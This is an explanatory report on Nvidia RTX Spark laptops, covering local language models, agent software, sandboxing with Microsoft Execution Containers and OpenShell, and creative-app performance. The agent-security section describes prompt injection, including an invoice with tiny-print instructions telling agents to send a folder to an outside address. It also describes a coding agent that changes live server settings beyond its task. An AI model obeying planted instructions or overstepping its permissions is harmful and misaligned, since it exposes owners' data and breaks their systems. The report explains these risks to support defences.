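There is less evidence about how good Bolt's answers are. Bartlett compared it with a 35-billion-parameter model on 47 requests from a personal agent, which each model had to sort correctly in three ways, and the two tied. Bartlett wrote down 13 predictions before testing and published the five that were wrong, which is good practice. But 47 short questions are too few to reveal a modest difference. Bartlett also turned off the models' reasoning and didn't test long chains of tool calls, which Nvidia made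 Bolt to handle. Still, the result suggests that 74 billion heavily compressed parameters aren't automatically better than 35 billion with less compression.

Qwen3.8 27B is an obvious alternative to Bolt. NVIDIA (2026) reports 131 tokens per second on a desktop RTX 5090 when the software drafts up to three tokens at a time. Scaling that speed by memory bandwidth gives about 22 tokens per second on a laptop with the full chip. RTX Spark desktops reached 13 in StorageReview's tests. Qwen needs less memory than Bolt, but Bolt should generate text somewhat faster.

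### The program that runs the model

Bolt comes in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, so llama.cpp is the natural choice for running it. llama.cpp loads the weights and accepts requests at an address on the PC. Hermes sends its requests there in the format OpenAI uses for its cloud service. Many other model programs and services accept this format, so the user can switch models without changing the agent.

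Ollama and LM Studio do the same job with simpler controls for downloading and choosing models. Unsloth also has a desktop app where the user searches for Bolt, downloads it and starts chatting. The command-line method in Unsloth's guide is much harder. It involves compiling a special version of llama.cpp, and the instructions are for Linux.

vLLM is better suited to a machine that handles many requests at once. Its developers designed it mainly for Linux servers, and Walker points out that RTX Spark can run Linux development tools inside Windows. Most people with one agent and one conversation have little reason to use it.

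Windows ML is Microsoft's system for running AI models inside ordinary Windows programs. It can use Nvidia's TensorRT software to prepare a model for the computer's particular graphics processor. A photo-editing program, for example, might use Windows ML to remove objects from pictures. The program's developer chooses the model, and the user may not know it is there.

Unsloth suggests starting Bolt with a context of about 4,000 tokens and increasing it as memory allows. That is enough for a short chat, but an agent's instructions and list of tools can fill it before the agent starts work. Bolt's cache is small enough that the owner of a 64GB laptop can choose the maximum context.

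### From the request to the result

Hermes can use Nvidia's agent skills to clean up the recordings. A skill is usually a set of written instructions, sometimes with small scripts, for operating a particular program. Nvidia offers skills for Broadcast, its app for improving sound and video; RTX Remix, which adds modern lighting to old games; and its Omniverse libraries for 3D simulation. In one of Nvidia's examples, an agent processes a batch of recorded clips in Broadcast.

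For the interviews, the job would go roughly like this:

1. Hermes sends Bolt the owner's request, along with short descriptions of the available tools and skills.
2. Bolt writes a request to list the files in the folder. Hermes runs it and adds the 20 file names to the model's input.
3. Bolt asks for the Broadcast skill, and Hermes adds its instructions to the input.
4. Bolt writes the command for the first recording. Broadcast removes the noise and saves a new file.
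5. Hermes adds Broadcast's report to the input, and Bolt goes on to the next recording. After the last one, it writes a short summary for the owner.

In this job, Broadcast processes the sound with its own AI models, and Bolt, the language model, only selects which commands to run. If each recording takes 150 tokens of commands and comments, Bolt writes 3,000 tokens in all, which takes less than two minutes at 29 tokens per second. Most of the remaining time depends on Broadcast's speed and the length of the interviews.

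Some skills were less ready than others at launch. Nvidia added native RTX Spark support and agent workflows to RTX Remix in version 1.6, released the following week. Walker's November post also lists Photoshop and ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video, among the applications Hermes can operate.

Many programs have no skill and no other way for an agent to send them commands. For these, H Company, a French firm, has developed models that use images of the screen to control the mouse and keyboard. NVIDIA said in June that it had helped double the models' speed and cut their memory use by 35%. The models were already available then, but the desktop app was only due "soon", and it isn't among the six agents in the October announcement. This method works with more programs, but the model has to process a new image of the screen after almost every step, and a button in an unexpected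 place can cause errors.

An agent that can run commands and change files can do damage, so Nvidia and Microsoft provide OpenShell and Execution Containers to limit what it may do.

### Sharing the graphics processor

The owner may want to edit a video or play a game while Hermes works. Bolt, Broadcast and the game then compete for the same graphics processor. On October 28, Nvidia added a setting that lets the user either favour the program in the foreground, so that it runs smoothly, or give the background agent more capacity, so that it finishes sooner (Rastogi, 2026, *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*).

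The control is in the NVIDIA App's advanced system settings. It works only if the user has also turned on hardware-accelerated GPU scheduling, a Windows setting that lets the graphics processor manage more of its own work queue.

Rastogi gives no measurements, so it is unclear how much either side gains. The setting should help most during prompt processing, which keeps the graphics processor busiest, but it can't add memory or memory bandwidth. Bolt takes up about 24GB at either setting, so a game that needs the rest may still run short of memory.

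### PAIR: using other computers at home

Another way to keep the laptop responsive is to run the model on a different computer. Personal AI Router (PAIR), which Nvidia introduced in September, connects PCs and Macs on a home network and sends each request to one that has the right model and isn't too busy. An RTX Spark laptop can use PAIR to run models for other computers or to send them its own requests.

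NVIDIA (2026) explains that an agent's sub-agents can send dozens of separate requests to a model, and on a single PC some of them have to wait. In StorageReview's test, the ASUS desktop generated only five tokens per second for each request when handling eight requests at once. A second machine could take half the requests, so each sub-agent would write faster.

The agent sends all its requests to PAIR at an address on its own computer, and PAIR passes them to a computer that serves the model. The agent's computer doesn't need a graphics processor, so an old laptop could run Hermes while an RTX Spark machine runs the model. Each serving computer already has the model's weights, so only text and other inputs travel over the network, and ordinary home Wi-Fi should be fast enough.

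PAIR sends each request to one machine and can't split a model between two, according to NVIDIA's *Route independent local AI requests across paired systems*. Two 64GB laptops can each run a copy of Bolt, but PAIR can't combine their memory to run gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than either has available.

PAIR's support for RTX Spark improved over the autumn. In September, NVIDIA described PAIR for Windows on Arm as experimental, and it worked only with Ollama and LM Studio. Version 1.0.0 added llama.cpp with CUDA for RTX Spark, and PAIR can install it automatically. On Windows machines with unified memory, PAIR may still show less graphics memory than is available.

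Prompts stay within the home only if the agent, the model and all the paired computers are local. Nvidia recommends pairing only trusted machines and reading its security policy before using PAIR on a shared network.

### Switchyard: local or cloud

Some tasks are too hard for any model that fits on a laptop. If the owner asks Hermes to compare the 20 interviews and draft a legal argument from them, a large cloud model will probably do better than Bolt. Switchyard selects which requests go to the cloud model.

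Nvidia released Switchyard as an open-source library on August 11. NVIDIA (2026) says it can work with any mix of open and proprietary models, and that developers don't have to rewrite their applications. It chooses a model for each request or each turn of a conversation. Developers can set it to prioritize quality, speed or cost, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hermes gained Switchyard on October 28, almost two weeks after the laptops went on sale.

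Nvidia says that Switchyard can cut costs by 74% compared with using only a leading cloud model, while accuracy falls by 6% (TechRadar, *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*). A laptop owner's results could be quite different, depending on how many tasks the local model can handle and how often the router recognises the ones it can't. A wrong choice by the router also does more harm with an agent than with a chatbot, because a mistake early in a task can spoil every later step. Similar routers already exist, including RouteLLM, LiteLLM and OpenRouter.

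Changing models mid-task has two further drawbacks. The cloud model can't use the cache Bolt built on the laptop, so it has to process the conversation from the beginning, and the provider normally charges for those tokens. The conversation also contains whatever the agent has read. If Hermes has already added the interview transcripts to the model's input, sending one hard question to the cloud may send the transcripts too. A user who chose local AI for privacy needs a rule that keeps such requests on the PC, even when the cloud model would give a better answer.

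### Models added after launch

Bolt can't transcribe the interviews because it doesn't accept audio. Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, released on October 28, is made for that. It turns speech in 40 languages into text, labels the speakers, translates, and answers questions such as what people decided in a meeting. Rastogi reports that it ranks first on a public speech-recognition leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

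Rastogi describes Transcribe as available on RTX Spark, but writes in the same post that the quantised versions for running it there are "coming soon". The unquantised model may already run on the most expensive machines. It has about 30 billion parameters, so at 16 bits it needs roughly 60GB, which fits within the share of memory available for graphics on a 128GB laptop but not on a 64GB one. A four-bit version would need only about 17GB, but until it arrives, most owners will need another speech model.

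Owners of the cheapest laptops gained more from Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB, which came out on October 23. NVIDIA (2026) started from Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and trained it further for conversation and tool use, so despite its name it isn't a smaller copy of the 74-billion-parameter Bolt. It needs as little as 4GB of memory, which leaves plenty for other programs on a 24GB laptop. Nvidia says it scores about 40% higher than the company's previous small model on tests of conversational agents. It is a reasonable choice for controlling apps or answering simple questions by voice, but it is unlikely to match the larger Bolt on a long task.

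The LFM3 models from the American company Liquid AI are also small. The family includes separate models for text, images and sound, and others for quick decisions, such as where to send a customer's support request. They run on RTX Spark through llama.cpp and vLLM, and Hermes, Pi and OpenClaw can use them. According to Liquid AI, the new 1.7-billion-parameter base model outperforms its previous 2.6-billion-parameter one.

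Nvidia continues to release models quickly. On December 3, it announced Nemotron 4 Super and a Nemotron 3.5 model for making decisions, as Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*. Bolt had come out seven weeks earlier.

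## How are agents on the PC kept within their permissions?

Two pieces of software can limit what an agent does on an RTX Spark PC. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a feature of Windows 11, restricts the files and network addresses an agent can use. Nvidia's OpenShell builds on MXC and adds rules that the PC's owner can set. These protections apply only if the agent's developer has built them in or the owner has set them up, and neither program checks whether the agent does its job well.

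### What can go wrong

A program on a PC normally has the same permissions as the person who starts it. An agent asked to tidy one folder could therefore also open tax returns and family photos, and it may be able to use any email or storage account the owner has connected.

Some of the danger comes from ordinary mistakes. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works. It may then conclude that changing those settings is the quickest way to finish, which could break the site.

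The text an agent reads is another danger. A language model receives the owner's request and the contents of a document as one series of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which of them are the owner's instructions. If an email contains an instruction to send files to a stranger, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can happen even when the model runs locally. *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* describes it as a real risk for agents that work with personal files.

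In June, Nvidia blamed the slow spread of agents on the difficulty of running them "securely and privately on users' primary PCs". At Microsoft's Windows event in October, Jensen Huang said of MXC, "Without it, nonstarter" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*).

### How Windows contains an agent

MXC left its preview stage on October 7, nine days before the laptops went on sale. An agent's developer lists the files and network addresses the agent needs, and Windows runs the agent in a container, a restricted environment that gives it access only to those. The developer can also put only part of the agent in the container, such as the code the model writes.

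When a program in the container tries to open a file, Windows compares the request with the list. The agent can't change the list, so it can't give itself more access by writing different code. In the website example, the developer would let the agent change the website's files but only read the server's settings. Windows should then block any attempt to change the settings.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of container. Process isolation is quick and light, and keeps the agent in the owner's Windows session. It suits coding agents, which run many short programs. Session isolation gives the agent a separate user account and keeps it away from the owner's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. It also lets Windows record which actions were the agent's, and suits long jobs that run while the owner does something else. In June, Microsoft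 planned to start with sessions that have no interactive desktop, which would rule out agents that work by clicking on the screen.

Microsoft was also working on a stronger barrier, a small virtual machine for agents that handle sensitive data or run code from unknown sources. Its antivirus program, Defender, also tries to detect prompt injection, and containers limit the damage from attacks that go undetected.

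On a work PC, the employer's IT department can set the rules too. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that since November, administrators have been able to find 60 types of agent on employees' computers and restrict those they haven't approved. At home, the agent's developer makes most of these decisions unless the agent also uses OpenShell.

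### What OpenShell adds

OpenShell puts the agent in a sandbox, which is the same idea as a container, and lets the owner decide what the agent may do there. NVIDIA divides the rules into four groups:

| Rules for | What they control | Can they change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Folders the agent can read or change | No |
| Processes | Administrator rights and risky system functions | No |
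| Network | Addresses the agent can contact | Yes |
| Models | Which local or cloud models receive the agent's requests | Yes |

The agent has no access to anything until a rule grants it. A separate program, the supervisor, checks every request that the agent sends over the network. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let the agent read but not change information on some types of online service. It also holds the owner's real passwords and access keys, and adds them to a request only after approving it.

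These checks are much more dependable than instructing the agent to leave other files alone, because a model can misunderstand or ignore instructions. A sandboxed agent, as NVIDIA puts it, lacks the technical permission to move data out unless a rule allows it.

The technical documentation mostly describes OpenShell on Linux, where the kernel enforces the file and process rules. On Windows, OpenShell relies on MXC for containment, so how well the file rules work on an RTX Spark laptop probably depends more on Microsoft's code than on Nvidia's. The rules are in a text file with a strict format, which is convenient for programmers, but most other owners will depend on the agent's app to offer sensible settings.

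### An example: sorting invoices

Suppose the owner of a 64GB laptop wants Hermes, with Bolt as its model, to sort a folder of 60 invoices. Hermes has to name each file by supplier and date, group the files by month, and list the amounts in a spreadsheet. It also has to check the owner's online accounting service to see which invoices are unpaid.

A short set of rules is enough for this job, and anything they don't allow is blocked. Hermes can read the invoice folder but not change it, and can write to a second, empty folder. It can also use a program that extracts text from PDFs, contact Bolt on the same PC, and read from the accounting service.

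OpenShell creates the sandbox and starts Hermes inside it. Hermes extracts the text of the first invoice and sends it to Bolt, which writes a command to copy the file to the second folder under its new name. The command succeeds because the rules allow access to both folders. Hermes then sends the accounting service a request to check whether the owner has paid. The supervisor approves the request and adds the access key as it leaves the sandbox. Hermes never receives the key, so it can't reveal the key by accident.

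One invoice contains an instruction in tiny print for AI agents to send the whole folder to an outside address. Bolt may follow it, but the supervisor blocks the connection because the address isn't in the rules.

The next invoice is in Swedish kronor, and Hermes tries to look up the exchange rate. The supervisor blocks this harmless request because that website isn't in the rules either. The owner can add the site without stopping the job. According to Blockchain News, an agent can propose a rule change, but a person has to approve it. If Hermes needed another folder, the owner would have to start a new sandbox, because the file rules can't change while the agent runs.

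The read-only rule is the one that should reassure the owner most. Without it, Hermes could delete an original invoice by mistake, and the sandbox would not block the deletion because the rules would allow changes to that folder. Because the originals are protected, the worst outcome is a badly sorted set of copies. Some jobs have to change the original files, and the owner needs a backup for those.

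Access rules don't prevent wrong answers. If Bolt reads €1,200 as €12,000, Hermes will enter the wrong amount in the spreadsheet, so the owner still has to check the entry.

Hermes could instead ask for permission before copying each of the 60 files, but most people would soon click "yes" without reading. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) presents the sandbox as a way to avoid this, because a coding agent can edit and test one project freely while the rest of the computer stays off limits. Individual approval makes more sense for rare actions with serious consequences, such as paying an invoice. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions", which leaves the choice to the agent's developer.

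### What stays on the PC

The invoices contain names, addresses and bank details. With these rules and a local model, their text stays on the laptop, except for what Hermes has to send to the accounting service to look up a payment.

That changes if Switchyard passes a question, along with the invoices, to a cloud model. OpenShell's model rules can keep such requests on the PC. This is safer than relying on OpenShell to disguise personal details, the other option NVIDIA announced in June. A filter may miss something, and even without names, the amounts and descriptions of goods can reveal a lot about a business.

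Windows, like the agent, may choose between local and cloud models. Millward reports that Microsoft planned an experimental preview of its own task routing for Windows in October. Data can also leave the laptop through messages. If the owner asks Hermes for the unpaid total through Telegram, the answer passes through Telegram's servers even though Bolt worked it out on the laptop.

Local processing also doesn't prevent mistaken deletions. The agent program acts on the PC's files wherever its model runs, so an agent with a local model can do as much damage as one with a cloud model.

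### Which agents had these protections at launch?

At least two of the six agents Nvidia named in its launch announcement had adopted MXC while it was in preview. GitHub Copilot's command-line version uses process isolation for the code its model writes, and OpenClaw runs its main components with MXC. 快科技's *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October release, also names OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that isn't one of the six.

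Hermes gained OpenShell on October 28, according to Rastogi, 12 days after the laptops went on sale. On December 1, Delgado wrote that Perplexity's Portable Computer would get a beta version of OpenShell support in its Windows app later that week.

| Agent | Protection | When |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (command-line version) | MXC | By June, in preview |
| OpenClaw | MXC; OpenShell promised | MXC by June, in preview |
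| Hermes | OpenShell | October 28 |
| Perplexity Portable Computer | OpenShell, in beta | Announced December 1 |
| Pi | OpenShell, if the user sets it up | Nvidia provides a guide |
| WorkBuddy | Unconfirmed | – |

People who wanted to sandbox Hermes on launch day could use NemoClaw, a more technical option. This free Nvidia package installs an agent inside OpenShell. Nvidia originally built NemoClaw for OpenClaw, but it has also supported Hermes since June. On a Windows PC, it runs in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets Linux programs run inside Windows.

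"Deny by default" applies only once an agent is in an OpenShell sandbox, and agents don't necessarily start in one. MXC is a toolkit that developers can choose to use, so Windows doesn't automatically contain the agents an owner installs. It is unclear whether Hermes turns on OpenShell the first time it starts, so owners should check the settings before giving it access to personal folders.

### How far to trust them

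There is little independent evidence, and the most critical assessments are of early versions. In the notes to its June preview, Microsoft warned that some of the rules MXC produced were too permissive and that nobody should treat MXC's containers as security boundaries yet. On Windows, that version couldn't yet allow some network addresses while blocking others. InfoQ (2026) likewise described MXC as early software that month and noted that no single approach to agent security had become dominant.

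Microsoft promised to fix the permissive rules before the general release and now presents MXC as ready for use, so the June warnings are a poor guide to the current version. But the release doesn't show that the containers can withstand a determined attacker, and outside security testers have had only two months with the finished product.

OpenShell is changing quickly. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in an online directory of security tools, lists version 0.1.6 on October 27, the day before Hermes gained OpenShell, and version 0.1.7 a week later. Version 0.1.6 prevented OpenShell's management program from starting unless the user had configured a secure way to log in. Version numbers this low usually mean the developers still expect to make major changes. According to the entry, OpenShell also logs every request it allows or refuses, so an owner can check afterwards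 what an agent tried to do.

In its guide to running Pi in OpenShell, Nvidia tells readers to use a fresh device or virtual machine with "no personal data, confidential information, or sensitive credentials". This may be a standard legal precaution, since the setup also includes software from other companies, but it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's promise in June of safe agents on people's main computers. The owner of a new laptop can apply similar caution by starting with copies of a few unimportant files and connecting email or accounting services only after the agent has worked reliably for a while.

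## How much does it speed up creative work?

Adobe says Photoshop and its video editor, Premiere, can run up to twice as fast on RTX Spark, but reports of the claim don't say what Adobe compared. The new Arm version of Illustrator, Adobe's drawing program, runs up to 30% faster than Illustrator does under emulation. Reviewers praise the chip's graphics, though several still prefer a MacBook Pro. RTX Spark has its clearest advantage with 3D scenes too large for any laptop graphics card.

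### What Adobe delivered, and when

In June, NVIDIA announced that Adobe was "rearchitecting" Photoshop and Premiere. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark vs Apple M5 Pro* reported that this was expected to double AI and graphics performance, but said the site had not tested the claim. Videomaker's *NVIDIA RTX Spark brings 12K editing to laptops* reported that the work was supposed to cover hundreds of tools.

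Buyers of the first laptops on October 16 got less than that. The launch announcement carried by Gibson offered native versions of Photoshop and Premiere as betas (unfinished public test versions). Stout reported the same day in *Adobe RTX Spark* that the faster versions would start to arrive "later this year". Adobe now put the gain at "up to" two times for AI processing, editing, colour and effects.

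More arrived by November 18, when Walker listed the following updates:

- Premiere uses Nvidia's TensorRT software to speed up four AI tools. Enhance Speech cleans up dialogue, Object Mask follows a person or thing through a shot, Scene Edit Detection finds the cuts in finished footage, and Auto Reframe crops a video to a new shape, such as vertical for phones.
- Photoshop's Remove Tool, which erases unwanted objects, also uses TensorRT. Camera Raw, the part of Photoshop that develops unprocessed camera files, now runs natively.
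- Illustrator and the page-layout program InDesign have native versions.
- Substance 3D Painter 12.2, which artists use to paint surfaces on 3D models, has a native version in public beta.

Photographers who bought a laptop for Photoshop's biggest promised change, a new image engine, had faster individual tools by late November but probably not the engine itself. Stout describes a redesign in which the graphics processor combines an image's layers, so that a blur or a light leak (a streak of stray light, as in old film photographs) appears on the picture while the user adjusts it. Walker writes that Adobe "previewed" the engine at its MAX conference.

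### Faster than what?

| Claim | Baseline | Where the work runs |
|---|---|---|
| Photoshop and Premiere: up to 2 times as fast | Not given | On the PC |
| Premiere: more than 50% quicker turnaround on H.264 video | Not given | On the PC |
| Illustrator: up to 30% higher performance | Its own emulated version | On the PC |
| Frame.io: about 5 times as fast at preparing footage for search | Not given | In the cloud |

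Illustrator's 30% speedup means a task that took ten seconds under emulation takes at least 7.7 seconds in the native version. Much of that gain only recovers speed lost to emulation, so buyers can't use it to judge whether Illustrator runs faster on RTX Spark than on an Intel laptop or a Mac.

The Premiere figure is harder to interpret. It concerns H.264, the most common format for finished video. A ten-minute export would take five minutes if "50% quicker" means half the time, or six minutes and 40 seconds if it means that Premiere processes 50% more video per minute. Walker mentions the gain right after listing newly supported camera formats, so the gain could come from the graphics processor, better software or both.

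Frame.io is Adobe's online service for sharing and reviewing footage. Stout reports that Adobe measured the fivefold gain on selected jobs in Frame.io's cloud system, so customers should benefit whatever computer they own.

Even if processing speed doubles, that reduces only the time an editor spends waiting. An editor who waits ten minutes of each hour for exports and AI tools would save five. They spend the rest of the hour watching footage and making decisions. Faster previews can help beyond the time they save, though, because people try more options when each one appears immediately.

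Apple also advertises with Adobe programs, claiming 35% more performance for the M5 Pro and M5 Max than for their predecessors, according to Tom's Guide. Adobe's "two times" and Apple's 35% are measured against different baselines, so the larger number doesn't mean a faster laptop.

### Which programs and plug-ins aren't native yet?

In late November, the clearest gap in Adobe's range was Substance 3D Painter, whose native version was still in beta. Professionals often avoid betas during paid projects because a bug could damage a file or delay delivery.

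Walker doesn't list After Effects, Adobe's animation and visual effects program, or Lightroom, its photo organiser. Either may still have a native version, so anyone who depends on them should check Adobe's current requirements before buying.

Plug-ins, which run inside another program, need to be checked separately because a fully native Arm program normally can't load one compiled for Intel or AMD processors. A photographer who installs the native Photoshop could therefore find that an old filter has disappeared. Using the emulated version may bring the filter back, but Photoshop would run somewhat slower. A component may also become native later than the main program. Photoshop had a native beta at launch, but Walker presents native Camera Raw as new in November.

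In June, Nvidia said more than 100 software companies supported the platform. RedShark News' *NVIDIA RTX Spark superchip wins support across post and VFX* names Blackmagic Design, maker of the video editor DaVinci Resolve, and OTOY, maker of the 3D renderer Octane. Support can mean anything from a finished native version to a plan for one. Jon Peddie Research's *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark* (2026) found Windows on Arm mature for general computing but less so for specialised programs.

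### Why large scenes need so much memory

A 3D scene contains the shapes of its objects, the images that cover their surfaces (textures) and an index that helps the renderer find which object a ray of light hits. Textures alone can fill a graphics card's memory. An uncompressed colour texture of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, at four bytes per pixel, takes up 0.27GB. A laptop RTX 5070 with 12GB of memory could hold about 44 of them and nothing else, while 90GB could hold about 335.

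Light bounces in all directions, so the renderer may need any part of the scene at any moment. If the scene doesn't fit in a separate graphics card's memory, some renderers leave part of it in the PC's main memory and fetch pieces as needed, which is slow. Others stop with an error, and the artist has to simplify the scene or render it on the main processor.

A 128GB RTX Spark laptop can give its graphics processor about 96GB of memory, so Nvidia's 90GB scene fits with little to spare. The 3D program often keeps its own copy of some of the data, which has to share the remaining 32GB with Windows.

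The ASUS ProArt P16 that Jon Peddie Research tested has 64GB of memory. At the recommended setting, ASUS's app reserves 31.8GB for graphics, and the owner can change the amount with a slider. If the graphics processor can also use half of the rest, it has about 48GB, which matches the three-quarters share in the early German reviews. A larger reservation helps with 3D scenes and AI models but leaves less memory for programs that run mostly on the main processor.

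The laptop RTX 5090 should render a scene faster than RTX Spark whenever the scene fits in its 24GB of memory, because it has about three times the memory bandwidth and 10,496 graphics cores to RTX Spark's 6,144. RTX Spark's extra memory doesn't make small scenes render faster.

Walker goes further for the desktop version of RTX Spark, promising scenes of more than 90GB "in real time". At 30 frames per second, a chip that reads 300GB per second can read at most 10GB per frame, so real-time work on such a scene is possible only if each view uses a small part of it, as in a walk down one street of a large city model.

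### High-resolution video and the video engines

Video editing needs memory because cameras compress their footage heavily and the editing program has to unpack it. An 8K frame has about 33 million pixels. For precise colour work, a program may store each pixel as four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes:

7,680 × 4,320 × 16 bytes ≈ 0.53GB per frame

The 96GB available for graphics on a 128GB laptop could hold about 180 such frames, or six seconds at 30 frames per second. A 12GB graphics card could hold 22 frames, less than a second. Programs keep only some frames in memory and often store them at lower precision, but several layers of 8K video with effects can still fill the memory of a small card.

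The hardware video engines are dedicated circuits that decompress footage for playback (the decoder) and compress the finished film (the encoder), leaving the graphics cores free for colour and effects. They use far less power than the main processor would for the same work, which saves battery.

The "4:2:2" in Nvidia's claims describes how a camera stores colour. The camera records brightness for every pixel but colour for only every second pixel in a row, because people notice brightness more. More basic formats store half as much colour detail as 4:2:2, which can leave rough edges when an editor replaces a green screen. Many good cameras record 4:2:2, but Nvidia's graphics processors before the Blackwell generation couldn't decode it in their video engines, so the main processor often had to.

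Nvidia's claims differ on the resolution of video that users can edit. In June, Creative Bloq's *Will Nvidia RTX Spark laptops end the Mac vs Windows debate* reported that users would be able to edit 12K 4:2:2 video, while Nvidia promises 8K in its October launch text. A 12K frame from a cinema camera has about 2.4 times as many pixels as an 8K frame. The October promise also covers work on battery power, which may be why Nvidia chose a lower resolution.

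The video engines handle common compressed formats such as H.264 and its successor HEVC, but they don't decode the raw formats from Red, ARRI or Canon cinema cameras. Those need separate software that runs on the main processor or the graphics cores. Premiere's November update improved support for several of these raw formats.

### Clearer previews in Blender 5.3

Cycles, a renderer in the free 3D program Blender, works out the colour of each pixel by following rays of light as they bounce around the scene. It picks the rays' directions partly at random, so an image made from a few rays per pixel looks speckled. Halving the noise takes four times as many rays, so a quick preview with 16 rays per pixel has about 16 times as much noise as a final image with 4,096.

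Blender 5.3 can clean up the preview with DLSS 4.5 Ray Reconstruction, a neural network Nvidia trained to predict the finished image from a noisy one. Videomaker describes it as a second-generation transformer, the type of network most language models use. An artist who moves a lamp can see roughly how the shadows and reflections will look without waiting for the noise to clear.

The feature works in the viewport, the window where the artist builds the scene, so it saves time on decisions about light and materials but doesn't shorten the final render. The network estimates detail that the few rays missed, so an artist should check fine patterns and small reflections in a full render before delivering the work.

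Ray Reconstruction needs a recent Nvidia driver and an Nvidia RTX graphics processor. This gives RTX Spark an advantage over Macs, but a laptop with a separate RTX card can use Ray Reconstruction too.

### Generating images and video in ComfyUI

In ComfyUI, users connect AI models and editing steps into a chain. Most image models start with random noise and turn it into a picture over a few dozen passes. Each pass processes the whole image at once, so calculation speed matters more than memory bandwidth, as it does in prompt processing.

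FLUX.2 dev, an open-weight image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, has 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 64GB, which fits only on a 128GB RTX Spark laptop. At four bits, they need about 18GB including scaling factors, which a laptop RTX 5090 can also hold.

A rough estimate shows how long one picture takes. The model treats an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 4,096 patches, and each parameter takes part in two calculations per patch:

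2 × 32 billion × 4,096 × 28 passes ≈ 7,300 trillion calculations

At the full chip's realistic peak of 500 trillion four-bit calculations per second, that takes 15 seconds. If the laptop reaches only a third of its peak, as the DGX Spark did when processing prompts, the picture takes about 45 seconds. The real time would be somewhat longer because the estimate leaves out the text prompt and the comparisons between patches. Nvidia rates the laptop RTX 5090 at about 1.8 times RTX Spark's calculation speed, so it should run the four-bit version faster by a similar factor.

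Generating a video takes much more computation than generating a single image, because the model has to produce many frames that fit together. Nvidia's RTX Video Frame Generation, available in ComfyUI, reduces this work by inserting new frames between existing ones. It can increase the number of frames up to fourfold, according to Videomaker. At that maximum, the video model has to generate only 75 of the 300 frames in a five-second clip at 60 frames per second. The inserted frames can smear when something moves quickly, so the method works better for a slow camera movement than for a dance. Another tool converts the clip to high dynamic range, which gives brighter highlights on screens that support it.

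### Against the MacBook Pro and other Nvidia laptops

Before RTX Spark went on sale, Notebookcheck compared laptops using Apple's M5 Pro and M5 Max with other laptops in PugetBench, which runs real editing tasks in Adobe's programs and DaVinci Resolve. Every machine used the same program versions. Both Apple chips clearly beat laptops with the GeForce RTX 5090.

This is a bad sign for RTX Spark, whose graphics processor is considerably slower than the RTX 5090. The result suggests that many editing tasks depend more on the main processor and the video engines than on graphics speed. RTX Spark's main processor is also slower than the M5 Pro's, especially in single-core work. Photoshop is likely to be affected most, since many of its operations can't use all 20 cores. Adobe's new engine could narrow the gap by moving more of that work to the graphics processor.

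Reviews since launch are consistent with this. In *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, Hardawar (2026) called the laptop the most powerful Surface yet but placed it behind Apple's. TechRadar's reviewer wrote that it "can't compete with the latest MacBook Pro" and recommended it only to creative professionals who need a lot of graphics power and also use many local AI tools. The reviewer preferred the 14-inch MacBook Pro even at a starting price of $2,899, partly because that price includes 1TB of storage and a better screen.

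Reviewers were more impressed by the ASUS ProArt P16. Bray (2026), in *Asus ProArt P16 (2026) review*, called RTX Spark "pretty darn good" and thought the ASUS showed the chip at its best. Jon Peddie Research rendered scenes on it with a beta of Blender 5.3 and rated the hardware as strong, especially the graphics processor. Nvidia supplied that machine, which had the full chip and cost $4,399.99, so its owner would expect it to do well. Even in the design magazine Creative Bloq, Evenden (2026) emphasised AI rather than editing, describing the P16 in *Tested* as "a premium laptop that's made for AI".

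None of these verdicts includes the time saved on a particular export. For photo editing and ordinary video, the evidence favours a MacBook Pro. A laptop with an RTX 5090 should be fastest for 3D scenes and image models that fit in its 24GB of graphics memory. RTX Spark makes most sense for larger scenes and models, especially in programs that need CUDA, which Macs can't run. Like RTX Spark, Apple's laptops share memory between the main and graphics processors, and the top models also offer 128GB, so a 3D artist whose software runs equally well on both systems has less reason to choose Nvidia.

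## Does it run existing Windows programs and games?

RTX Spark runs most Windows programs written for Intel and AMD processors, though usually more slowly than versions made for Arm. The main exceptions are programs that need their own drivers, including the anti-cheat software in some online games. *Spielen auf RTX Spark* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners supported hundreds of games at launch, but that Call of Duty won't follow until 2027. Nvidia's promise of more than 100 frames per second depends on DLSS, a set of AI tools that generate part of what the player sees.

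### How Windows translates a program

A processor can run only instructions from its own instruction set. Intel and AMD chips use one called x86, and Arm chips use a different one. Windows on Arm therefore uses an emulator called Prism to translate x86 programs as they run.

Prism translates short blocks of x86 instructions into equivalent Arm instructions and runs those. It saves each translation, so it translates a loop only once, however many times the loop runs. When the program needs Windows to open a file or draw a window, native Arm code in Windows does that at full speed.

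Translated code is still slower than code compiled for Arm, partly because reproducing one x86 instruction can take several Arm instructions. x86 chips also have stricter rules about the order in which one core sees another core's changes to memory, so Prism sometimes has to add instructions to enforce those rules on an Arm chip.

NoobFeed's *Nvidia RTX Spark Challenges Traditional Laptops With ARM Processing and Blackwell Graphics* puts the extra load on the main processor at about 10%. This is a rough figure from a demonstration, and the extra load varies by program.

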